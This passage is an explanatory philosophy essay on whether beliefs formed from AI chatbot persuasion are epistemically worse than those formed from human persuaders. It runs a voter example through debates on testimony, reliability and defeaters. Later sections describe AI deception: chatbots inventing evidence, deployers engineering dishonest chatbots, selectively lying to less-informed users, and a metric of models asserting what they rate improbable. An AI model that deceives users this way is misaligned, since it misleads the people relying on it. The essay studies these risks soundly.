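# Is persuasion by AI epistemically worse than persuasion by people?

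## What it means to call AI persuasion epistemically worse

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence, today mostly chatbots, to change what people believe, want or do. It interests epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, because people get so many of their beliefs from others. Some philosophers hold that a belief picked up from a machine is worse, as a belief, than the same belief picked up from a person. Others see no difference in principle, since people also make mistakes and lie.

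Suppose a voter, Joan, opposes a plan to tax profits from selling shares at the same rate as wages. She types with a chatbot for ten minutes and comes to support the plan. Her neighbour Peter, who also opposed it, changes his mind after talking with a canvasser for ten minutes. The chatbot and the canvasser gave the same two reasons. One was that, in fairness, two people who gain the same amount in a year should pay the same tax, whether they worked for the money or sold shares. The other was a report that when another country made this change, revenue rose and investment did not fall. What could make Joan's belief worse than Peter's?

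The question matters more because chatbots can be effective persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that leading AI systems change minds more effectively in text conversation than professional canvassers and champion debaters do. Political campaigns reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters.

### Three meanings of "worse"

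Joan's belief might be less rational than Peter's, given the evidence each of them has. It might be less likely to be true. Or her belief might be fine on its own, while the practice of forming beliefs this way damages what her society knows. One of these charges can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Rationality concerns how well a person responds to the reasons and evidence she has, not where she got them, as McKenna (2025) points out in *Sophistry on steroids?*. In an example close to Joan's, McKenna describes a chatbot built to offer good arguments for cutting taxes, above all on the very rich. A user thinks the arguments over and becomes much less confident that the rich should pay more. This doesn't seem irrational, since the user has taken account of new evidence. Joan and Peter are likewise equally rational, so long as they weighed the same reasons with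 the same care and neither had special grounds for distrust. A person who works through the tax question alone may gain something that both of them lack, but McKenna suggests that this is better called "understanding" than "rationality".

Suppose that the chatbot gets figures of this kind wrong one time in five and the canvasser one time in fifty, and that neither Joan nor Peter suspects this. They are still equally rational. But what Joan was told about the other country is more likely to be false, so the belief she bases on it is less likely to be true.

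The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* illustrates the same gap with two versions of a case. Wilma has known Fred for years to be truthful, and he tells her that Barney has been at the stonecutters' conference all day. In one version Fred knows this. In the other he makes it up, which is out of character, and happens to be right. Wilma hears the same words and is equally alert to signs of insincerity in both versions, yet she seems to know where Barney was only in the version where Fred knows. Philosophers still dispute how much of a hearer's justification depends on the speaker. If some of it does, a defect on the chatbot's side could make Joan's belief less justified even if Joan has done nothing wrong.

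A person can also be irrational to hold a belief that is probably true. Suppose the chatbot is right ninety-nine times in a hundred, but a newspaper Joan trusts has wrongly reported that the chatbot invents its figures. Joan has no way of telling that the report is wrong, but she believes the chatbot anyway because it flattered her.

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes risks to humanity's collective capacity to form accurate beliefs. This differs from harm to individuals because the collective capacity could suffer even where each person does well. Suppose the chatbot is a little more accurate than the average canvasser. Everyone who switches to it gains slightly, but if the whole town switches, everyone gets the same figure from the same source, and if it is wrong, nobody has heard a different one. A hundred canvassers would make more mistakes between them,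 but they wouldn't all make the same one, and neighbours comparing notes might catch some.

So an error rate for chatbots is directly relevant to whether Joan's belief is likely to be true. It is relevant to whether she is being rational only if she has some evidence of it. To judge what the town knows, we also need to know how many people listen to the same chatbot.

### What counts as persuasion

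Daniel O'Keefe, who wrote a textbook on persuasion, defines it as a deliberate and successful effort to influence someone's state of mind through communication, where that person keeps some measure of freedom. McKenna (2025) uses this definition in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*. An effort that fails is only attempted persuasion, and a stray remark that happens to change someone's mind is a different kind of influence. A persuader also wants the person's attitude to move in a particular direction.

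The condition about freedom excludes coercion and manipulation. A canvasser who hinted that Peter's landlord would hear how he voted would be coercing him. Manipulation is harder to define. The article *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation* quotes Wilkinson's definition of it as influence that "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". A chatbot would be manipulating Joan if it made up a midnight deadline so that she would stop thinking and agree. Merely informing someone lacks the direction that persuasion requires. A web page that lists the current tax rates may change Joan's mind, but its writer wasn't trying to move her either way.

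These categories overlap. McKenna describes a historian who presents facts in a neutral tone but picks only the ones that flatter a favourite figure. The historian is offering evidence but is still being manipulative. A chatbot could do the same to Joan using only true statistics, by telling her about the country where investment held up and leaving out two where it fell.

Most of the philosophical argument concerns rational persuasion, which means changing someone's attitude only by giving reasons, which the person recognises and acts on. Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, whose definition McKenna borrows, spell this out in four conditions. A rationally persuades B to adopt an attitude if:

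- (i) A causes B to adopt it;
- (ii) A does so only by giving B reasons for it;
- (iii) B adopts it because B recognises at least some of those reasons;
- (iv) A intends all of this.

Joan changed her mind through the conversation, so condition (i) holds. Condition (ii) holds if the chatbot used only the fairness argument and the report about the other country, without flattery or false urgency. On a strict reading, the report must also be correct, because an invented statistic only appears to be a reason.

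Condition (iii) is about Joan, and we can't tell from a transcript whether it is met. McKenna imagines someone whose arguments for higher taxes don't convince a listener, but make the listener curious enough to do some research and find different reasons that do. The speaker gave reasons and the listener ended up agreeing, but the speaker did not rationally persuade the listener. Joan, likewise, might have come to agree because the chatbot was patient with her, or because her party backs the tax.

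McKenna separates the kind of persuasion someone attempts from the rationality of the resulting belief. A message full of arguments can succeed because it suits the hearer's politics. A film of a factory farm with hardly any narration states no reasons, yet a viewer who concludes that factory farming is wrong may be responding to good reasons. So the fact that the chatbot stuck to arguments does not by itself make Joan's belief rational, and showing her a film would not by itself have made it irrational.

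### Whose intention?

Under condition (iv), persuasion is intentional by definition, so a chatbot without intentions cannot persuade. Many people think that AI systems have no mental states and therefore no intentions. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna considers dropping intention from the definition, or arguing that AI systems do have intentions, and finds neither promising. McKenna prefers the philosopher Luciano Floridi's approach, which treats AI as a technology of persuasion, much like radio or television, where the intentions are the broadcaster's.

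On this view the persuader is the deployer, meaning the person or organisation that sets an AI system to persuade and chooses its aim. The four conditions then apply to the deployer. A campaign rationally persuades Joan if it uses the chatbot to change her mind, it does this by having the chatbot give her reasons, she changes her mind because of those reasons, and the campaign intends all of this.

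The comparison with radio is slightly inexact, because a broadcaster can know what the script contains, while a chatbot's deployer may not know which reasons it will offer Joan, or even exactly which opinion she will end up with. McKenna suggests that it may be enough for the deployer to intend that she adopt some attitude based on some reasons the system provides.

The gap is wider when no deployer has any such aim. Burtell and Woodside (2023) observe in *Artificial Influence* that systems nobody explicitly designed to persuade may do so in practice. Joan might have asked a general-purpose assistant to explain the tax and been won over by its explanation, even though the company behind it had no view on the tax. By the definition, nobody would have persuaded her. This case matters because, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots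 every week, sometimes about politics, and these exchanges can shift their views.

Whether the AI intends to persuade Joan matters little to the epistemic question. Whether her belief is rational, or likely to be true, depends on what she read, how she interpreted it and how often output of that kind is correct, none of which requires the AI to have intentions. Intentions are still a clue to whether the output is reliable. A deployer who wants Joan to support the tax has a motive to slant the facts, and she would benefit from knowing that.

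### Believing an argument and believing a speaker

Only one of Joan's two reasons depends on trusting the chatbot. She can judge the fairness argument by thinking about it, and it would be just as good if she had found it on a scrap of paper. But she could not go through the other country's accounts in ten minutes, so she took the chatbot's word for the report about that country.

Philosophers use the term "testimony" for cases where someone is told something and believes it on the speaker's word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes Jennifer Lackey's distinction between two kinds of testimony. Speaker testimony requires a speaker who intends to convey information, while hearer testimony requires only that the hearer reasonably takes the words to convey it. A chatbot's report can therefore count as hearer testimony whether or not the chatbot has intentions.

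McKenna writes that a hearer can assess an argument without knowing its source when it turns on logic or concepts, or when she already has the knowledge to check its factual claims. Often she can't, and the best she can do is ask whether the person giving the argument cites data accurately and uses it fairly. Arguments about policy usually have parts of both kinds. Whether the tax is fair and whether it would raise any money are separate questions, and the fairness argument and the revenue report each address only one of them. If Joan needs both to make up her mind, part of her conclusion rests on trust, even though all of it reached her as an argument.

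Melchior (2024), in *Bootstrapping and Persuasive Argumentation*, states two principles that show how doubt about a source affects whether an argument should persuade. The first is that it is rational to believe a conclusion because of an argument only if one believes enough of its premises. The second is that anyone who doubts that a source is reliable should suspend judgement on what it reports. So if Joan doubts the chatbot, she should suspend judgement on the revenue report. She may then believe too few of the premises, in which case the argument should no longer persuade her, even though its logic is unchanged.

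Doubt of this kind can be about a source's reliability or its credibility. Reliability is how often what a source says on a given kind of question is true. For example, a friend may be nearly always right about which music she likes and often wrong about politics. Source credibility is how far a source deserves belief, given its competence, sincerity and accountability. A botanist who studies poison oak deserves more belief about a suspicious plant than a neighbour who knows a little about plants. A chatbot might have an excellent record on tax figures even though nobody is accountable for its mistakes. Whether sincerity and accountability matter beyond a good record depends on why speakers deserve belief, which philosophers dispute.

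Someone who learns that a source is unreliable gains an undercutting defeater, information that removes a reason's support for a belief without being evidence that the belief is false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology* gives the example of a factory visitor who sees widgets that look red, then learns that red lamps are shining on them. The widgets may still be red, but their appearance is no longer a reason to think so. Similarly, if Joan learned that the chatbot invents statistics when it has none, she should stop relying on the revenue report, but she would have no new reason to oppose the tax, and the fairness argument would be unaffected. News that investment had collapsed in the other country would instead be a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the report false.

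Facts that a believer doesn't know can also keep a belief from being knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a well-known case in which Henry, driving through the countryside, looks at a real barn in a district where almost every other "barn" is a papier-mâché fake. He is justified in thinking that he sees a barn, and he is right, but he seems not to know it, because almost any other "barn" there would have fooled him. Joan is in much the same position if she gets a correct figure from a chatbot that usually gets such figures wrong. Her belief is rational, but it is true by luck. If she learned about the chatbot's record, her belief would no longer be rational either.

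*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* extends this worry from single sources to argument in general. It predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes, and that such systems may well not be reliably truthful. The paper contends that once arguments from these systems are everywhere, their prevalence alone undercuts beliefs that people form through argument. If that is right, Joan would have reason to doubt more than the figure she could not check, because a persuader that can make false conclusions look well supported could do so with an argument about fairness too. Peter would have reason for the same doubt, since his canvasser may have got the script from a chatbot.

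## The case that AI and human sources fail in the same ways

Anyone who thinks Joan's belief about the tax is worse than Peter's has to say what about chatbots makes it worse. Robin McKenna, a philosopher at the University of Liverpool, argues that it isn't enough to say that chatbots get things wrong, because people do too, unless chatbots are worse in this respect. This is the symmetry argument, and people can easily mistake it for a stronger argument than it is.

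### The argument that McKenna rejects

In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna criticizes what he calls the Rationality Argument, which in its simplest form holds that it is irrational to change your mind because of what an AI system tells you. He quickly rejects this version because he is only considering systems that offer arguments and evidence, which it is rational to respond to.

A better version appeals to source credibility. Joan had to take the chatbot's word for the revenue report. If she has no good reason to trust a chatbot, she shouldn't accept the report or be persuaded by an argument that depends on it.

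Some philosophers would add that believing a speaker involves a relationship between persons, which a machine can't have. McKenna mentions this view but points out that other accounts of trust may extend to AI. His main objection is that the credibility version simply assumes that AI deserves less trust than people do.

### McKenna's reply

In steps, the reply goes roughly like this:

1. AI systems make things up, and they inherit errors and biases from their training.
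2. People lie, make mistakes and obscure the facts.
3. So the mere fact that AI is sometimes unreliable does not set it apart from people.
4. We should trust AI less than people only if it is typically less reliable, and perhaps only if it is far less reliable.
5. Leaving aside people who use AI to deceive, we have no reason to think that it is.
6. So we have no reason to think it irrational to be persuaded by AI in cases where it is rational to be persuaded by a person.

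Hardly anyone would dispute steps 1 and 2, and step 3 follows from them. Someone who thinks that sincerity or accountability matters in its own right would reject step 4. The argument depends mostly on step 5, which is a claim about what the evidence showed when McKenna was writing, so a good study of how often chatbots and people are wrong could overturn it.

The word "far" in step 4 also matters. Suppose the chatbot gets 4% of its figures wrong and the canvasser gets 2% wrong. Someone who knew both rates could still rationally believe either source, since even the chatbot is right 96% of the time. To show that Joan is irrational to believe the chatbot, a critic would have to show that it has a much higher error rate and that Joan has some evidence of this. A small gap would be enough for the milder charge that her belief has less support than Peter's.

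### Less rational than what?

McKenna also considers a milder charge, that being persuaded by AI, even if it isn't irrational, leaves people less rational than they would otherwise have been. This is a comparison, so the critic has to say what people would have done otherwise.

McKenna argues that few people can think through more than a few issues alone. Joan can think about fairness by herself, but she can't work out what happened to another country's tax revenue that way. For that she needs either an AI or other people, whether she talks to them or reads what they have written. McKenna doesn't count the internet as a third option, because anyone who uses it is probably dealing with both people and AI.

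So chatbots should be compared with other people, who vary enormously in reliability. McKenna imagines two friends who want to talk about the fall of the Gaddafi regime in Libya. One is extremely well informed and trustworthy, so talking to this friend is an excellent way to form rational beliefs about what happened. A chatbot's summary would be less specific and probably less good. The other friend is ill informed and untrustworthy, and the chatbot would be a better source. McKenna concludes that a chatbot is no substitute for the well-informed friend, but he doesn't think this is much of a criticism, because few people are that well informed about a wide range of topics.

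The verdict depends on which human sources we compare the AI with. Suppose that the well-informed friend is wrong about Libya 3% of the time, the chatbot 10% and the ill-informed friend 35%. Someone who would otherwise ask the well-informed friend with probability *q*, and the ill-informed friend the rest of the time, can expect an error rate of 3*q* + 35(1 − *q*) percent. Switching to the chatbot would therefore improve this person's accuracy if they would otherwise ask the well-informed friend less than about 78% of the time.

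If Joan knows which of her friends follows tax policy, she can ask that one, and the fact that her other friends know less is no defence of the chatbot. McKenna's point about scarcity is stronger for someone who has no such friend or can't tell which friend it is.

The right comparison also depends on what we are trying to decide. If Joan is wondering whom to ask, she should compare the chatbot with the people she could ask. An election regulator considering a ban on campaign chatbots should compare them with the canvassers and leaflets that campaigns would use instead. Someone who claims that AI persuasion is worse in general has to compare it with a typical human persuader, and it isn't obvious who that would be. AI systems vary too. One that looks up its sources and one that answers from memory may differ as much as the two friends do, and as models improve, the well-informed friend has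 to do better to beat them.

### What "both make mistakes" leaves open

Steps 1 and 2 of McKenna's reply would still be true if people were wrong 2% of the time and chatbots 40%, or the other way round, so they can't show which source is more reliable. Similarly, knowing that two surgeons both lose patients doesn't help anyone choose between them, because one might lose one patient in fifty and the other twenty.

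A gap like this grows when an argument relies on several facts. Suppose the case for Joan's tax depends on three figures all being right, and a source's errors are independent. If the source is wrong 2% of the time, the probability that all three figures are right is 0.98³, or about 94%. If it is wrong 40% of the time, the probability is 0.6³, or about 22%, though Joan might find the two arguments equally convincing.

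There are three conclusions that someone might draw from the symmetry argument:

- **No presumption against AI.** We shouldn't distrust a claim merely because it came from an AI.
- **Equal average reliability.** AI systems and people are right about equally often.
- **No systematic difference.** AI systems and people fail in the same ways, so a listener can treat them alike.

McKenna's premises support at most the claim that there is no presumption against AI, which is all he needs to answer the Rationality Argument. They don't support equal reliability, because they contain no error rates. If researchers had carefully compared chatbots and canvassers on thousands of claims about tax, finding no gap would be good evidence that they are about equally reliable, but the lack of a known gap would tell us almost nothing if nobody had looked.

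The symmetry argument is best read as an argument about the burden of proof. Anyone who claims that AI persuasion is worse must give evidence that AI is less reliable or point to some other relevant difference, but the claim that the two are equally good needs support too.

When there is no evidence either way, where the burden of proof lies depends on a dispute about testimony, which *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) summarises. Anti-reductionists hold that beliefs based on testimony are presumptively justified, so people may believe what they are told unless they have a reason not to. Reductionists deny this presumption and hold that people need ordinary evidence that a source is trustworthy, such as its past record.

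A reductionist can agree with McKenna that there is no special presumption against AI, but only because reductionists trust no source by default. Joan has dealt with people all her life and has some idea of when they exaggerate. If she has never checked a chatbot's figures, she has less reason to believe it than to believe people, even if nobody has shown that chatbots are worse. An anti-reductionist is more likely to let her believe the chatbot without checking, provided that the presumption in favour of testimony covers machines as well as people.

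*The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) makes a parallel argument about AI systems' reports of their own inner states. It objects to relying on AI testimony about other subjects while dismissing it on this one without a principled reason. People need not believe the reports, and they can still adjust how much they trust an AI according to the subject, the difficulty of the task and the system's record. By the same reasoning, Joan shouldn't refuse to consider what a chatbot says about tax, but she could give its figures very little weight if its record on figures were poor.

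People don't seem to start with a presumption against AI. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that participants in an experiment on reasoning questions relied on AI advisers 83% of the time and on human advisers 65%. This doesn't show which advisers deserved more trust, but it suggests that too much trust in AI may be a practical danger, as well as too little.

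### How the failures differ

Two sources with the same error rate can still differ in ways that matter to a listener. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that AI errors are unusual in their pattern. A person's mistakes tend to cluster at the edges of what they know. Someone who makes one error in calculus will probably make others, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Schneier and Sanders write that language models make mistakes seemingly at random across all subjects, and sound just as confident when they are wrong as when they are right.

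Suppose Joan asks a canvasser and a chatbot the same hundred questions, and each gets five wrong. The canvasser says "I'm not sure" about ten answers, including all five wrong ones. If Joan ignores those ten, the remaining ninety are all correct. The chatbot sounds sure about all hundred, so she can't tell which five are wrong. The two are equally reliable on average, but the canvasser is more useful to her.

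Schneier and Sanders also describe some failings that chatbots and people share. Small changes in wording can change a model's answer, and pollsters know that the same is true of people. Some of the tricks that get models to break their rules, such as pretending to be someone else, also work on people. But a listener can ask a chatbot the same question ten times in slightly different ways and compare its answers, which would annoy a person. Models have improved greatly since Schneier and Sanders wrote, and some of the patterns they describe may have faded. Still, their article shows that two sources can both make mistakes without making the same kinds of mistakes.

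AI and human sources could also differ in a way that has nothing to do with errors. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) holds that chatbots increasingly meet reliabilist standards for knowledge but fail internalist ones. Roughly, reliabilists require that a belief come from a process that usually gets things right, while internalists require that the believer have reasons for it that they can access by reflection. The paper argues that passing knowledge from one person to another depends on the internalist standard. If that is right, a very accurate chatbot might still have no knowledge to pass on to Joan. But she may have good reasons of her own for believing what it tells her, such as its track record. So the objection casts more doubt on whether she gains knowledge from the chatbot the way Peter might from an expert than on whether she is rational to believe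 it.

Another difference is that the same fault may do more harm in an AI than in a person. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, notes that we tolerate a lot of mild deception from each other. For example, a carmaker may advertise its safety award without mentioning that a rival won a more credible one. Tarsney argues that this is tolerable partly because we have learned to expect it, and partly because people have roughly similar abilities, which limits how far anyone can mislead us without lying outright. An AI that is much better at choosing which truths to tell could mislead people further without lying outright, and could do so to millions at once. He concludes that AI should meet stricter standards than people do.

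*Truthful AI* (2021) reached a similar conclusion for different reasons. Ordinary ways of holding speakers responsible don't carry over easily to AI, and strict standards may be less burdensome for AI systems, since they could plausibly meet higher standards than people and could be easier to check. If so, being as truthful as the average person is a low standard for a chatbot. Neither Tarsney nor *Truthful AI* shows that Joan was irrational. Both address what we should require of AI systems, and we could reasonably require more of them than of people even if the two were equally reliable now.

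McKenna has since accepted a difference between AI and human sources that affects what listeners can know. In *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, Ari Deller predicts that the way developers train AI will make it more persuasive than truthful, because people can tell when something has persuaded them but often can't tell whether it is true. Convincing bad arguments would then become so common that being convincing would no longer be a sign of a good argument. In his response to Deller, *Persuasive Capacity, Not Persuasive Power*, McKenna (2026) agrees that beliefs based on AI arguments face an undercutting defeater, meaning a reason to doubt that the arguments support them, but thinks the number of arguments is enough to produce it. AI can very easily produce arguments for every side of an issue. Many of the conclusions will contradict each other, so many of the arguments must be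 bad, and nobody will have time to examine more than a few.

McKenna then applies a symmetry test to Deller's argument. Intellectuals also argue convincingly for conclusions that contradict each other, so many of their arguments must be bad too. Yet few people would say that nobody can learn from an intellectual's argument. He thinks the best explanation is that people produce arguments slowly, so there are fewer to deal with. On this view, AI differs from human intellectuals only in how many arguments it produces.

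It isn't clear that quantity alone can make convincingness a worse guide to whether an argument is good. If half of ten arguments are bad and half of ten thousand are bad, a convincing argument picked at random is equally likely to be bad in either case. McKenna compares AI arguments to moissanite, a gem that passes a standard test for diamonds. The test stopped being useful once moissanite filled the market, but that happened because the share of fakes went up. The share of bad arguments would go up only if AI arguments were worse on average than human ones, or if the effort of writing arguments had been keeping some of the bad ones out. The first is the claim about reliability that McKenna found no reason to accept in 2025. The second seems plausible but needs evidence. He has a better case when he says that large numbers of arguments overwhelm people's ability to check them, since a listener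 who can't check has to rely on how convincing an argument sounds.

### What is lost by setting bad actors aside

Step 5 of the symmetry argument leaves out people who use AI to deceive. McKenna agrees that they are a problem, but he sets them aside because it is easy to show that misuse is bad, and because any powerful technology can be misused. He asks whether there would still be something wrong with AI persuasion if the companies and campaigns behind it offered real arguments for conclusions they endorsed, or at least wanted people to accept. That is a fair way to isolate the question about AI itself.

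The comparison is lopsided because the human failings in step 2 include lying, while the AI failings in step 1 are all accidental. This makes it a comparison of AI used honestly with people in general, including liars.

Suppose, using invented figures, that honest canvassers get 3% of their claims wrong, dishonest ones get 30% wrong, and one canvasser in five is dishonest. Canvassers as a group are then wrong 8.4% of the time. If a chatbot run by an honest campaign is wrong 6% of the time, it looks better than the average canvasser, even though it makes twice as many errors as an honest one. But if one campaign in five sets its chatbot to mislead, and those chatbots are also wrong 30% of the time, the average for chatbots is 10.8% and canvassers look better. Which source looks more accurate can therefore depend on whether we include deliberately misleading sources on both sides, on neither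 side or only among the humans.

We can fairly compare honest AI with honest people to learn something about the technology, or compare the chatbots people actually meet with the people they actually meet, which is closer to what a voter needs to know. The second comparison must include engineered dishonesty, because it depends on how many deployers want to mislead and how easily they can make an AI do it.

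Joan also doesn't know whether the campaign behind her chatbot is honest. Under McKenna's conclusion, she may believe the chatbot much as she would believe a person if nobody has set it up to deceive her, but she can't apply this until she has some idea how likely that is. Peter has the same problem with his canvasser, though he can at least ask the canvasser whether he believes what he is saying, and watch him answer.

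### When AI might be the better source

Some philosophers think the difference between AI and people can favour AI. Lange (2025) argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, meaning sources with much more knowledge of a subject than we have that can help us learn about it. For instance, they may read scans more accurately than doctors. If such systems exist, we need to decide how far to defer to them.

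Lange considers a view he calls AI preemptionism, according to which the answer of a system that is a recognised authority should replace your own reasons instead of being added to them. The argument for this starts from track records. Suppose the system answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, you answer 70% correctly, and your errors are independent of each other. You will disagree on about 32 questions in every hundred, and the system will be right about 28 or 29 of these. If you have nothing else to go on, you will be right less often if you habitually overrule the system than if you defer to it.

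Lange nevertheless rejects preemptionism. Users of a very accurate system may assume that it has already considered everything they know, when it hasn't. Systems that also shape what people see can make it hard for them to notice that something has gone wrong, particularly as AI doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might. And a doctor who swaps her own reasoning for a bare verdict may be left with no reasons at all. Lange prefers what he calls a total evidence view, on which the system's answer is a weighty reason to be considered along with the others. The user should defer to a recognised authority by default, but hold back if:

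- the question falls outside the area where the system has proved itself;
- there is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors;
- a comparably reliable person or system disagrees;
- the user has evidence that the system probably didn't consider.

Lange thinks that few current systems qualify as authorities. Some medical imaging systems come close, because they do one narrow job and have been through rigorous clinical testing. Joan's chatbot probably doesn't qualify, because nobody has shown that it is reliable about the effects of tax policy. Lange also borrows a definition of authority from the philosopher Christoph Jäger, which requires a source to be prepared to help people reach their own epistemic goals. Joan's goal is to find out whether the tax is a good idea, but a campaign's chatbot is meant to win her support.

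So Lange's view is more favorable to AI than McKenna's in some cases and less favorable in others. He agrees that a machine's claim can deserve belief, and adds that it can sometimes deserve more belief than an expert's. But he thinks the system must first be shown to be reliable, and that it isn't enough that nobody has shown it to be unreliable.

Tom Stafford is also optimistic, but because of how AI persuades. His *Language models are persuasive* discusses two large studies from December 2025. In one, models discussing elections in the United States, Canada and Poland relied mostly on politeness and evidence. The other, on British political issues, compared several strategies, including some that psychologists had developed for changing minds. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, and conversations with more information were more persuasive whatever the strategy.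 Tailoring the message to the individual made only a small difference.

Stafford thinks this is good news about people. It suggests that chatbots have no secret technique for getting around our judgement, and that they change minds the same way a well-prepared person does. He also thought the models weren't especially persuasive. That part of his case is out of date, given the results Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues have since published, but his main point doesn't depend on it. If AI is more persuasive because it offers more good evidence, then people who talk to it are changing their minds for good reasons, and we should be pleased.

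The word "good" overstates the finding, which is that people respond to what looks like evidence, and an invented statistic looks like evidence too. Stafford acknowledges that in the British study the more persuasive models tended to be less accurate. Their inaccuracy doesn't seem to have made them persuasive, since telling a model to ignore the truth didn't make it more persuasive. But a person who changes her mind because of a false figure has still been misled, whether or not a true figure would have worked as well.

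He expects this to correct itself in the long run, because people will stop trusting models that keep telling them false things. He compares chatbots to books, which people have been able to fill with lies for thousands of years. Fact-checkers, newspapers and arguments with friends help us deal with those lies. This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks persuasive machines will make truth irrelevant, but the comparison is weaker for a private conversation. A reviewer can read the same book as everyone else and warn them about it, but Joan's chatbot wrote its case for her alone. Unless she shows it to someone, nobody outside the company or campaign that runs the chatbot is likely to check the figure about the other country.

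## The case that an AI's dishonesty can be engineered

McKenna left deliberate deception out of his argument so that he could ask about AI itself. A critic can answer that this leaves out the main difference between AI and people. To spread a falsehood about the other country, the campaign behind Joan's chatbot needs only one person to write a few sentences of instructions, and the chatbot will repeat the falsehood to everyone who logs on. The campaign behind Peter's canvasser has to find people who are willing to lie on the doorstep.

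### What holds human liars back

Suppose the canvasser knows that investment fell in the other country but plans to tell Peter that it didn't. He has to keep the true story and the false one apart while he answers questions. He may feel guilty, and he may get caught if Peter looks up the figure or a colleague talks to a journalist. A chatbot can't lose friends by lying and, as far as anyone knows, has no conscience. On this view, its developer and deployer determine how honest it is.

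*Truthful AI* makes much of this argument using the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig's list of four forces that control behaviour: law, social norms, the market and the physical world. Many laws against falsehoods require an intent to deceive, which is hard to prove when no person chose the words. Social norms punish liars by damaging their reputations, but people may not know who is behind a chatbot, and whoever it is can say the false statement was an accident. The market makes it hard to hire people to lie, because any of them might become a whistleblower, but a campaign that uses a chatbot needs hardly any accomplices. Only the physical world works about as well as before, since Joan won't believe that her street has flooded if she can see that it's dry, whether a person or a chatbot tells her.

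The number of accomplices can greatly affect the chance that a lie is exposed. Suppose a campaign asks 300 canvassers to repeat a figure that they know is false, and each of them has a 1% chance of telling the press, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the campaign uses a chatbot instead, and only three people know its instructions, the chance is about 3%.

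A campaign could get around this by lying to its canvassers too, so that they repeat the false figure in good faith. But if Peter asks which study the figure comes from, or whether it covers small firms, a canvasser who was told only the figure has to say that he doesn't know. A chatbot with permission to invent evidence can make up a study to answer each question. *Truthful AI* also warns that an AI could tell falsehoods to the people who know least about a topic and the truth to those who know more, so that the people best able to expose a falsehood never hear it.

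### Having a stake in the claim

McKenna discusses a related worry, which he calls the Sophistry Argument. People who try to persuade others have "skin in the game". The canvasser either believes what he tells Peter about the tax or has to pretend to, since he would persuade few people if he admitted that he didn't believe it. If a chatbot has no beliefs, it isn't committed to the claim or pretending to be.

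Having nothing at stake is not obviously a bad thing. McKenna replies that people often lie because they have something at stake. This is a good reply, but "stake" can mean two things. A mountain guide who is roped to her clients has a stake in being right about the ice, because she will fall too if she is wrong, and this gives them a reason to expect the truth from her. A car dealer has a stake in being believed about the gearbox, whether or not it works, and that is a motive to lie.

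Peter's canvasser mostly has a stake in being believed, though he has some stake in being right if he will have to live with the tax. The chatbot has no stake in either, but its deployer does. A company that sells a general-purpose assistant will lose customers if they notice it keeps getting things wrong. But a campaign that runs a chatbot for the three weeks before an election needs Joan to believe it only until she votes. So the deployer's incentives matter more than the chatbot's lack of a stake.

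McKenna thinks a more promising version of the worry draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit. For Frankfurt, a liar cares about the truth because he wants to hide it, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether what he says is true, as long as it serves his purposes. McKenna suggests that an AI is indifferent in a more literal sense, since it has no attitude to the truth at all. A chatbot will write an argument that eating meat is wrong and then, if asked, an argument that it isn't.

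McKenna compares persuasive AI to the sophists, who taught rhetoric for money in ancient Greece and whose name came to mean, perhaps unfairly, clever but misleading argument. A sophist is an "arguer for hire" who will argue for any conclusion without endorsing it. If we distrust sophists, McKenna reasons, we should distrust persuasive AI as well.

The sophists were people, though, so the comparison doesn't separate AI from human persuaders in general. Barristers also argue for whoever hires them, and nobody is misled, because everyone in court knows how the job works. An arguer for hire can also be useful. If Joan asks a chatbot for the best case on each side of the tax question, she may learn more than she would from a canvasser who knows only one. The problem arises when one side has hired the arguer and the listener doesn't realise it. Peter can infer a little from a volunteer giving up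 his Saturday for the tax, since people rarely do that for policies they think are bad, but Joan can't infer anything similar from the chatbot's enthusiasm.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) propose a measure of indifference to truth. They record the probability a model assigns to a statement and, separately, whether it asserts the statement to a user. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between the two. If a model asserts what it rates as probable and denies what it rates as improbable, *r* is close to 1 and the index is close to 0. If its assertions are unrelated to its estimates, the index is close to 1. A model that always contradicted its own estimates would have an *r* of −1 and so would also score 0. This fits Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit, because a consistent liar has to keep track of the truth.

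If these estimates are anything like beliefs, McKenna's description is too simple. A model may represent what is true and still output something else, and how often it does so depends partly on how people have trained and instructed it.

### How a chatbot comes to mislead

On the traditional definition, deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to believe something that you think is false. This is hard to apply to a system that may have no intentions or beliefs, so researchers often use definitions that require neither. *Truthful AI* counts a false statement as a lie if it was strongly selected to benefit the speaker, with little or no pressure to make it true. *AI Deception* (2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than telling the truth. Engineered dishonesty is a tendency to mislead that a developer or deployer gives an AI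 through instructions or training.

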